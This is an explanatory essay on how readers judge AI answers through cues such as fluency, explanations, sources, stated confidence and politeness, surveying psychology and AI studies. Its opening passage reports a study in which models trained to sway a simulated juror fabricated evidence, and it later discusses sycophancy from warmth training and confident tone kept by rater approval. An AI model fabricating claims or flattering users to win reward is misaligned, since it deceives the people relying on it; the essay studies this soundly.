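Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a similar effect in newer models, with a reward unrelated to accuracy. Two small Qwen3 models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while another model played the juror and reported after each turn how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record, but its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief had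 moved. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so honest persuasion could earn a high reward too, but the reward didn't distinguish it from dishonest persuasion. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling the models which strategies were acceptable and penalising the others. The trials had no human participants, and the model that played the juror also identified the fabrications, so the counts may leave out fabrications it couldn't recognise.

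Made-up evidence is more like a plain falsehood than a misleading tone, although its detail may also make the case seem well researched. The result still bears on whether manipulation requires knowledge, because when Wei and colleagues asked the trained models about their own fabrications, the models often accepted them as true, and did so more often as training went on. A definition that requires the influencer to know about the mismatch between cue and accuracy might not count such a model as manipulative, but the exploitation condition still could, because training kept whatever persuaded the juror.

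### What readers can still use

When a cue stops indicating accuracy, readers don't necessarily form more false beliefs. In the earlier invented example, the AI answers were true more often than the human ones, although fluency didn't indicate which answers were true. Suppose the chatbot on the question site corrected people's mistakes as well as their prose, so that 95% of all answers were right. Readers who stayed 90% confident in polished answers would be slightly too cautious. Polish still wouldn't help them find the remaining errors, but only 5% of polished answers would be wrong, compared with 10% when polish was informative. The rise from 49% to 72% in Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's experiment also suggests that training on approval can improve accuracy when the model and the reward have the necessary information.

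A single model's output may also keep some cues that correlate with truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback on their answers talked to an AI assistant that argued for true answers in some conversations and false ones in others. It persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer, but still 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Something must have helped them tell the difference, perhaps the quality of the arguments or what they already knew.

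In a version of the task where the assistant gave hints instead of holding a conversation, feedback helped people cut their reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%, while their reliance on helpful ones hardly changed. Outside an experiment, someone who asks a chatbot about a historical date or a drug interaction may never learn whether the answer was right.

Readers can also turn to other cues. Cui and colleagues found that after the AI tool arrived on Freelancer.com, the relation between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, grew 22% stronger. They found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed. This suggests employers coped, at least for the first few months.

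Reputation is a sensible alternative cue, since it was still associated with five-star work in Galdin and Silbert's later data. But it can't replace the information that proposals used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about applicants explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that the old proposals had signalled. When they simulated the old market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total hiring barely changed, so a similar shift could have occurred despite the stable totals that Cui and colleagues observed.

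A newcomer has no reputation to show, however good she is. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that scientific reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may similarly judge it by the author's university instead. Researchers who have difficulty writing in English would then lose some of the benefit they have gained from language models.

Kubsch thinks readers should judge the content of AI answers, because there is little else to judge them by. References, for example, are worth checking but not trusting on sight, since a model can produce a false one as easily as a real one. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature; 44.5% of their references were fabricated.

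But judging content takes knowledge. In Kubsch's main example, a student asks an AI system why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the system answers that each bounce uses up some of the ball's energy, a student who remembers that energy is conserved can reject the answer at once. The system might instead answer that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates some of its kinetic energy. This is also wrong, but to see why, the student has to look past the terminology and remember that gravity restores on the way down the kinetic energy it removed on the way up. A student who has never learned this can still leave the question open and ask a teacher.

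## Fluency and apparent expertise

A student who can't tell whether gravity dissipates a ball's energy can still judge an answer by how easily it reads and how much its writer seems to know. These cues don't always go together. A tax lawyer's letter, for example, can sound expert but be hard to read. There is much more research on how far people rely on such cues than on how well the cues indicate truth.

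### Ease of processing

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person processes information, so the term describes the person's experience rather than the prose. Good writing usually makes information easier to process, but so do repetition, legible type and a familiar accent. A badly written slogan is fluent for someone who has heard it a hundred times, while an elegant proof may take her hours to follow.

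The fluent and clumsy answers in the earlier invented examples differed in how well they were written, which is only one of the things that can make an answer easy to process. Most of the psychological evidence concerns other causes, so applying it to well-written AI text requires care.

### Whether ease has gone with truth among people

*Judging Truth*, a review by Brashier and Marsh, gives a reason to expect that claims that come to mind easily are more likely to be true. People hear the one true version of a claim more often than any particular false version. Suppose ten people tell a child the capital of Argentina. Seven say Buenos Aires, and three each name a different wrong city. The right answer will then come to mind most easily. If the three mistaken people all say Montevideo, the right answer's advantage shrinks to seven against three. If most people share a mistake, the wrong answer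 will come to mind most easily. For example, many people have heard that camels store water in their humps, but the humps contain fat.

This argument is about repetition and includes no measurements. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, openly assume that fluency is generally valid. They complain that laboratory work gives it a bad reputation because researchers deliberately design experiments in which relying on it misleads people. That is a fair reason not to judge everyday life by such experiments, but it doesn't show how valid fluency is there.

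Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, measured the validity of a narrow kind of fluency, the speed at which people recognise a name. They timed 160 students recognising the names of American cities, German companies, music artists, athletes and billionaires. They then took pairs of names that a student had recognised at noticeably different speeds, and predicted that the name recognised faster belonged to the larger city, the richer athlete and so on. The validity of these predictions, calculated with Gigerenzer and Goldstein's ratio, was 0.66 for cities and 0.58 for companies and music artists, where guessing would score 0.50. The predictions do better than chance because newspapers mention big cities more often, and people recognise often-mentioned names faster.

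In another of their experiments, 80 students chose the larger of two cities, the company with more revenue or the artist with more sales. When they recognised both names, they chose the one they recognised faster in 74% of pairs of cities, 63% of companies and 68% of artists. Yet speed was, if anything, a worse guide for artists than for companies (0.55 against 0.58 in a similar experiment). The students still may not have relied on speed too much. Someone with nothing else to go on should always follow a cue that beats chance, and the students may also have known other things about the artists that supported the same choice.

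These figures show that speed of recognition is a modest guide to the size of things, but not whether a claim that reads easily is more likely to be true. Hertwig and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had systematically analysed the validity of fluency, and two specialists they consulted agreed.

### How far people rely on ease

In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true, varying only the colour of the text. There were 32 statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in colours that stood out well against the white screen, such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. The students called the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and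 the clearer ones significantly more often.

The colour of a sentence is no evidence about Chilean geography, so the students relied on a cue with no validity. But the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Brashier and Marsh cite a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies in which repetition had a larger effect, between 0.39 and 0.49 standard deviations, and a single earlier exposure can be enough to produce an effect. They also describe experiments in which people found rhyming aphorisms more apt than unrhymed versions, and believed trivia more when a native speaker read it aloud than when someone with a foreign accent did. The rhyme experiments are the closest of these to a test of writing style.

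In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people learn from experience to take ease of processing as a sign of truth. If so, different experience should teach them the opposite. Unkelbach trained participants on statements whose colours made the false ones easy to read and the true ones hard. Participants then judged new statements less likely to be true when the colours made them easy to read. In a further experiment, participants trained this way also became more suspicious of statements they had seen before. That transfer may be fragile, because it did not appear in a later experiment that varied colour and repetition independently.

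People can also learn to rely on ease less without reversing its meaning. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, used obscure statements, such as one about how an alloy called Zirkalloy reacts to neutrons, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. (Unkelbach had trained people on easy ones, such as the formula for water.) All the statements were true, but the researchers rigged the feedback so that some participants learned that judging by readability gave right answers, and others learned that it didn't help. Across five experiments, the first group relied on readability more than the second.

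This is encouraging, since it means that a mismatch can correct itself, at least where people find out whether they were right.

Warnings work much less well than feedback. Brashier and Marsh report that telling participants to expect some false statements seems to halve the effect of repetition, but that a warning describing the effect doesn't remove it. People recognise the earlier statements with over 90% accuracy, so the effect doesn't persist because they miss the repetition. An explanation does help with handwriting. According to Greifeneder and colleagues, people rate essays higher when the handwriting is legible, but stop doing so once someone explains that legibility affects how easily they read. So the woman who knows that a chatbot's style is no guide to its accuracy may or may not manage to ignore the style. That would depend on whether AI prose affects readers more like repetition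 or more like handwriting, which would have to be tested.

Repetition also has its largest effect when people judge repeated and new statements side by side. If well-written prose works the same way, it should influence readers most when they see polished and clumsy answers together, as they did on the question site before everyone who guessed at answers had a chatbot.

### When clarity ends an inquiry

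Ratings of how true a claim seems may not capture all the harm fluency can do. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought enough. Like other shortcuts, this one is hard to do without, but anyone who can make people feel they understand when they don't can get them to stop thinking before they find the flaws.

People use the feeling of clarity as a cue that they understand a matter well enough to stop inquiring. They can be wrong about this even when every claim they have read is true, so even an accurate explanation can exploit the shortcut. A patient who reads a clear, accurate account of a drug's benefits may feel that he has the whole picture and never ask about the side effects.

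Nguyen thinks it is more effective to imitate understanding than to make a text easy to read, because ease of reading alone may not make people abandon an important question. Imitating understanding means giving people the sense that everything fits together and that they can now explain new cases quickly. Conspiracy theories do this by letting people explain any event as the work of the conspirators. Some official statistics do it too. The Human Development Index reduces the quality of life in a country to one number, which lets anybody rank countries. People who design a system of thought to feel clear have an advantage over people who are trying to get things right, because they can leave out every awkward complication.

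The technique works best where mistakes are hard to notice. A collapsed bridge shows engineers that their theory was wrong, but a mistaken theory of morality or society produces no such obvious failure, so people who hold one never get the kind of feedback that taught Scholl's participants to rely less on ease.

Nguyen doesn't require that anyone intend this. A government office might adopt a numerical score to keep its accounts in order, and other offices might copy it because it makes a complicated matter feel clear. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher A. W. Eaton, says that the seductive effect is then part of what the score is for. By the same reasoning, a model's habit of giving tidy explanations would meet the exploitation condition if training preserved the habit because raters enjoyed feeling that they understood.

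Nguyen calls his starting point a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The psychologist Adam Alter found that people given questions in a hard-to-read font were more likely to reconsider their first answers, which offers some indirect support. But Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, point out that later studies have raised doubts about how robust that effect is.

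### Fluent falsehoods from AI

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested whether readers can tell fluent falsehoods from fluent truths. They prepared short scholarly summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. The false ones contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B", but matched the true ones in length and tone. The 81 non-expert participants rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10. Among unlabelled texts, the false ones averaged 6.28 and the true one 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the readers fell into a "fluency trap".

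This comparison uses only 81 ratings, because each participant rated three texts but only one without a label. For one group, the unlabeled text was a true one about quantum computing. For the other two groups, it was a false one about silk or matcha. The comparison is therefore between different people reading about different subjects. If readers tend to be warier of quantum computing than of tea, that alone could have lowered the ratings of the true text.

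A p value of .43 means that if readers rated the two kinds of text alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large 43% of the time. It doesn't show that they do rate them alike. Calculating from the published figures gives a range of plausible differences, from an advantage of about 1.7 points for the false texts to an advantage of about 0.7 points for the true text. The result is therefore good evidence that these readers were poor at spotting these falsehoods, but it can't rule out a slight ability to do so.

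All the texts were fluent, so even a much larger study of this kind would not show whether readers would have believed clumsy versions less. The participants' explanations are better evidence of whether fluency was to blame, though people are often wrong about what influenced them. One said that the texts "sound believable and well written", and another went by how the wording flowed.

The study also does not measure how well fluency indicates truth in AI text, because its false summaries were, by design, as polished as the true ones. In an ordinary sample of a model's answers, the false ones might be less polished, for instance if the model writes more awkwardly on topics where it makes more errors.

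In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how 21 patients used AI for advice about diabetes, and had seven physicians score answers from four AI models. They use the term "fluency illusion" for polished answers that seem more authoritative than their clinical content warrants. They noticed this pattern but did not estimate how closely polish and accuracy go together. The physicians scored clarity and accuracy separately, though, so one could use scores like these to make such an estimate.

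Ease of reading and sophisticated language can also be conflicting cues. Among the AI-assisted scientific preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, more complex writing was associated with less success. Complex writing is usually harder to read, so the easier papers in that group did better. For those papers, ease of reading would have been a better guide than long words.

### How a novice judges an expert

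A reader who can't judge an answer can try to judge its source. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a version of this problem in which a novice who has no opinions of her own that she trusts must decide which of two disagreeing putative experts to believe.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, is better than the vast majority of people at believing truths and avoiding falsehoods about it, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. A person can have a reputation as an expert without being one. An answer can also sound expert even when its writer has no reputation, as is usual with text on the web.

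He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out from other people whether each witness was there, and she can learn how well each did on an eye test. In another of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

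These checks are useful because the witness doesn't control their results, as he does the vividness of his story. Technical terms, long explanations and lists of references are more like the story than the eye test, since the writer chooses them and anybody who can imitate an expert's writing can supply them. A record of past answers that somebody else has scored is much harder to fake.

In people's writing, the signs of expertise were probably some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to pick up a field's vocabulary without learning some of the field. But neither Goldman's discussion of what a novice could be justified in believing nor the comparison with eyewitnesses gives a figure for how well any of these signs correlates with knowledge. A language model can use the vocabulary correctly and still be wrong, as in the answer that used the work-energy theorem to explain the bouncing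 ball.

For a model, the nearest thing to an eye test is its score on similar questions. The score is useful for deciding whether to consult the model, but not for deciding which of its answers to believe. Kubsch advised judging the content instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising when experts disagree, because novices lack the advantage that training gives experts. That seems right for disputes at the edge of a science, but less so for the bouncing ball, where a little school physics is enough to judge the answer.

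### Explanations

An expert can usually say why an answer is right, so an explanation is a natural sign of expertise. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's judgements. Their 308 participants answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI model called Theta. Theta's answers were sometimes wrong, and they came with or without a paragraph of explanation and with or without three links to sources.

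| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When no sources were given, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. With neither sources nor an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so it isn't a general tendency.

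The explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions, as we would expect from Nguyen's argument. When the answer was right, the share who would have asked one fell from 71.4% to 28.2%. Part of this drop is harmless, because the obvious follow-up to a bare "yes" is "why?", which an explanation already answers. But the drop was nearly as large when the answer was wrong and people had good reason to keep asking.

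Kim and colleagues measured how much people rely on explanations when judging answers. They made answers with explanations wrong exactly as often as answers without them, so an explanation was no sign of accuracy in the experiment. Explanations still raised agreement by about eight points on average. Whether that increase is too much in everyday use depends on how often explained answers are right compared with unexplained ones, which the study did not measure.

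The content of an explanation can be a better cue than its presence. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as 213 million, about half of the 430 million it gave for South America. In this small set, 12 of the 21 answers with consistent explanations were right, compared with none of the three with contradictory ones. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory than when they were consistent.

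Three explanations are far too few to estimate the cue's validity reliably. The researchers also got them in 2024 by asking ChatGPT to defend answers they knew were wrong, which may produce more contradictions than a model's own mistakes do. The cue could also weaken, since training in Wen and colleagues' experiments made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent without making many more of its answers right.

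### Length and technical vocabulary

The explanations in Kim's experiment were up to 180 words long, while the answers without them were about a sentence long, so some of the effect may have come from length. A further version of the answers, with a paragraph of the same length that gives no reasons, could separate the effect of length from that of explanation. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to prefer longer answers and more detailed explanations, and they suggest that models give explanations without being asked because they are trained on human preferences.

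A preference for long answers is evidence that people rely on length only if they also believe long answers more, and it doesn't show whether long answers are right more often. Zhang and colleagues report both length and accuracy for two sets of answers from GPT-4o mini, a small older model. Answers to questions that play on popular misconceptions averaged 98 words, and 25% contained false claims. Answers to questions about recent events averaged 54 words, and 6% contained false claims. This difference doesn't establish that long answers are less accurate, because the first set of questions was designed to trip models up, and the AI judge had no reference answers for the second set, so it may have missed errors. Testing whether length indicates accuracy would require comparing long and short answers to the same kind of question.

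Technical vocabulary can also mislead because a term can itself be false. "Theanine-B" is an invented chemical name that resembles L-theanine, a substance found in matcha. A chemist might question the invented name, but to most readers it looks as learned as the real one. The false and true texts in Zhang's study had equally scholarly styles, so the results don't show how much the vocabulary added to their credibility.

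### Sources

Sources were the only addition in Kim's experiment that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. With an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 6 points.

A link gives readers evidence only if they follow it; otherwise, its presence is just a cue. Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had sources. Forty-five wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources disagreed with it. But others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for having no links.

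The sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate, because the researchers took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and looked them over. If the links had been broken or invented, people who clicked would have had a warning, but people who only looked would have been misled. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of good sources that readers can check, but not how well the presence of a reference indicates that an AI answer is true. That would depend on how often the model attaches references to its mistakes.

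Zhang and colleagues designed a display meant to spare people from clicking through to sources. A panel beside each text shows how many of its claims a computer has matched to sources, for example "5/5". With the panel, participants' ratings averaged 8.08 for the true texts and 3.93 for the false one, a gap of 4.15 points. The gap was 1.66 points with a plain "Made with AI" banner.

However, the panels in this experiment were always right, because the researchers filled them in by hand. They tested the automatic version separately, on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, of which 41 contained false claims. The density of matching sources did no better than guessing, with a validity of 0.47, as measured by how often an accurate answer scored higher than an inaccurate one. Part of the trouble is that a popular misconception has plenty of web pages to support it. Adding a check on whether the model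 gave consistent answers when asked repeatedly raised the figure only to 0.54. (The consistency check did better alone, at 0.60.)

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the four-point gap as an upper limit on what such a panel could achieve. If readers trusted an automatic panel as much as they trusted the perfect one, they would rely heavily on an almost worthless cue. A company that knew this and kept the panel because it made answers more convincing would be manipulating its users, even if every link in the panel was real.

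## Expressed confidence and politeness

Readers can judge how far to trust an answer from a panel reading "5/5" or from how sure the speaker sounds. The confidence heuristic is the shortcut of believing people more when they sound surer. Politeness may also affect what people believe, though it is less obvious what politeness is a sign of.

### Why a confident speaker can be worth believing

Reputation can keep confidence informative, as Kubsch argued, but only if people discover mistakes often enough. Suppose a firm diagnosis earns a mechanic $100 of work whether or not it is right, while a hesitant one earns her nothing. If customers discover that a firm diagnosis was wrong, she loses $500 in business. If they discover every mistake, she gains from sounding firm only when the chance that she is wrong is below one in five, so they can take a firm diagnosis as a sign that she is at least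 80% sure. But if they discover only one mistake in five, a firm wrong diagnosis costs her $100 on average, which cancels out what she earns from it. She then has nothing to lose by sounding firm about a diagnosis she knows is false, so her firmness is no evidence that she is sure.

This only works if listeners punish a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that they do. According to The Psychologist, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not, and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. Accuracy alone can't explain the reversal, since both witnesses had made a mistake, but the confident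 witness lost more credibility because she had been sure of something false.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue when they know nothing else about a speaker, and stop relying on it once they see how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Making that comparison seems to take some sophistication. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports experiments in which children of five and six judged speakers by their confidence and their accuracy, but only adults penalized speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

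Confidence can lose its validity even when nobody is bluffing. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, a summary of work by the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells, an eyewitness's confidence is informative when she first identifies a suspect but much less so by the trial. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a witness who picks somebody out with low confidence, hears from the investigating officer that this was clearly the right decision, and is more confident the next time anyone asks. The jury eventually hears an honest but mistaken witness testify with great confidence, and convicts. The witness isn't exploiting anything, since she believes what she says. But an officer who reassured her because juries believe confident witnesses would meet the exploitation condition.

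### Calibration

A speaker is calibrated when her confidence matches how often she is right. For example, about 80% of the claims she is 80% sure of should be true.

Suppose three friends each answer 20 quiz questions and get 15 right. Priya is 90% sure of ten answers, of which nine are right, and 60% sure of the other ten, of which six are right. She is perfectly calibrated. Tom gets the same questions right, but he says he is certain of the first ten and 80% sure of the rest, so he is overconfident. Lena says she is 75% sure of every answer. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

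Tom's surer answers are right 30 percentage points more often than his less sure ones, exactly as Priya's are, so his confidence does help a listener judge which of his answers to trust. It is a valid cue even though it is poorly calibrated. A listener who takes Tom at his word will believe him too much, but one who knows he is overconfident can correct for it. In experiments on memory and general knowledge, most people are overconfident like Tom, but they are also surer when they are right than when they are wrong.

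### Confidence as a number

A language model will usually state its confidence if asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this statement is just more generated text. A model can learn from its training text how people talk when they are confident without learning how often they are right, which is a reason to expect poor calibration. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) are poorly calibrated and report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

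Some larger models do much better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions included hard arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

They scored the models with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Someone who says 90% adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong. On the quiz, Priya scores 0.165, Lena 0.1875 and Tom 0.19. A person who guesses blindly among four options and says 25% each time can also expect 0.1875, which is the benchmark's baseline.

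Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 0.103 each. Five of the 15 models did worse than the baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, scoring 0.367. The two Gemini models are from the same company and generation but ranked at opposite ends, so a user who has learned to trust one model's stated confidence can't safely assume that another's is as reliable.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but it can still show whether confidence was a valid cue. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, as Lena would, it would have scored 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, which is possible only if its confidence tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, compared with the 0.208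 that giving 70.5% every time would have scored. By this comparison, the volunteer's confidence was a better guide than Gemini's, although their Brier scores were nearly equal.

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite relation in medicine. Openly available models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered multiple-choice questions from Arabic medical exams, and then the same questions machine-translated into English. Higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy in both languages, with a correlation of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English, although most of the models scored lower in Arabic.

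A patient shouldn't take the models' confidence as a sign that they are right, but what else he can conclude depends on what the correlation compares. If it holds among the answers of a single model, he should trust that model's hesitant answers more than its confident ones. If it arises mostly because the more boastful models did worse, it is a reason to avoid those models but doesn't help him judge which answers to trust from the model he uses.

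### Confidence in words

Few people ask a chatbot for a probability, but they notice whether it says "it is" or "I think it might be". Humans use such phrases loosely, but a model could use them consistently, so that its "perhaps" always meant about 60%.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To estimate a model's actual confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question many more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this figure over all sentences containing a given phrase.

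Within one kind of task, the average for a phrase predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different kind of task. A user who has learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers about history may therefore misjudge it in answers about science.

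Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the agreement between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the larger of the Qwen models they re-examined. So it may be worth noticing whether a model hedges, but not which hedge it picks. Even whether it hedges concerns only the model's confidence, and a model that wrongly says every time that camels store water in their humps would count as fully confident.

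Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared how confidently models worded their answers with whether those answers were correct. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, with examples that prompted the models to express certainty or uncertainty. Three annotators per language then rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. Phrases like "I think" counted as weak, "it is most likely" as moderate and "I am 100% sure" as strong. Classifiers trained on these ratings scored the Llama models' phrases.

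Strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. These rates are too high for phrases that express near-certainty, so the models were badly calibrated. Strong wording could still be a valid cue if strongly worded answers were wrong less often than answers overall. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, against about 19% of all its answers, so strong wording was some evidence that it was right. The figures were 38% and 41% for the smaller Llama model and 36% and 33% for the larger one, so for those models strong wording was practically worthless as evidence.

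All three models date from 2024, when models rarely expressed confidence in words unless prompted. Most of their answers were plain statements.

### How people respond to it

Rathi and colleagues also measured reliance. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and showed them hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on replies with strongly worded openings about 65% of the time, and tended to rely even more on those with plain openings, such as "The answer is". People take the absence of a hedge as confidence, so the confidence heuristic can increase reliance on a reply even when it isn't strongly worded.

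GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but this gave Japanese speakers no extra protection. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is ordinary politeness, than in English.

It is hard to tell whether these people relied too much on confident wording, though the paper's title suggests they did. Nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right, so someone who accepts two thirds of them and looks up the rest may be too cautious. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 70% of its strongly worded Japanese answers, so relying on such answers 79% of the time, as participants did in Japanese, would be far too much for that model. Participants didn't know which model they were dealing with. The error rates also come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so multiplying the two,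 as Rathi and colleagues do to calculate the risk, only roughly estimates how often people would accept a confident mistake.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by comparing a model's confidence with people's confidence in it on the same questions. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally can't see. They then showed people the model's answer with its usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

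The scores measure how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's confidence in the same models scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

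People also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the models answered only 50 to 63% of them correctly. Participants used to seeing models answer easier questions would have trusted them too much here, even if their trust was about right in daily life.

In a further experiment, the explanations began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers rotated these versions among participants, so the wording was unrelated to accuracy. The wording still strongly affected people's confidence. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports the suspicion that part of the effect of explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from their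 length.

The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence followed accuracy much more closely, so the confidence heuristic worked well when the cue was valid. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, though. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to give better answers themselves.

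Displaying the model's probabilities may not be enough, either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult visual puzzles and an AI that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw its probability for every option were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that accepting the AI's answer when its most probable option was well ahead of the next, and otherwise keeping the person's answer, would have been right 69.5% of the time. The gap may be exaggerated, since the group had 20 people and the rule was devised after the fact, but it suggests that people can rely too little on a valid cue as well as too much on a worthless one.

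Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible origins for a model's confident tone. Training may have kept the tone because raters preferred assured and detailed explanations, in which case it could meet the exploitation condition. Or a model that has already written an answer may simply continue with the text that best fits it, which will sound confident. In that case the model, like the man with the deep voice, would not be manipulating anyone.

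### What politeness indicates

Unlike a confident tone, politeness isn't supposed to mean that a claim is true. A neighbour who asks kindly after your bad knee and recommends an ointment has shown that she wishes you well, but the curt pharmacist knows more about ointments. Social psychologists distinguish judgements of warmth, about whether someone means to help or harm, from judgements of competence. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) applies this idea to AI and defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions.

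People who wish you well are less likely to lie to you for gain, and Levy counts apparent goodwill among the things by which people sensibly judge testimony. But well-meaning people can still be ignorant, and goodwill sometimes makes them less candid. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep relationships smooth. Someone who trusts the ointment because the neighbour was kind has treated a cue to goodwill as a cue to accuracy, which can mislead her even if kindness indicates goodwill perfectly.

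The environment also changes with a chatbot. There is no agreed record of which models mean well, so nobody can calculate how reliably politeness indicates a model's goodwill. It may not indicate the company's goodwill either, since a careless company's model can apologise as nicely as a careful one's. Researchers can, however, measure how well politeness indicates accuracy.

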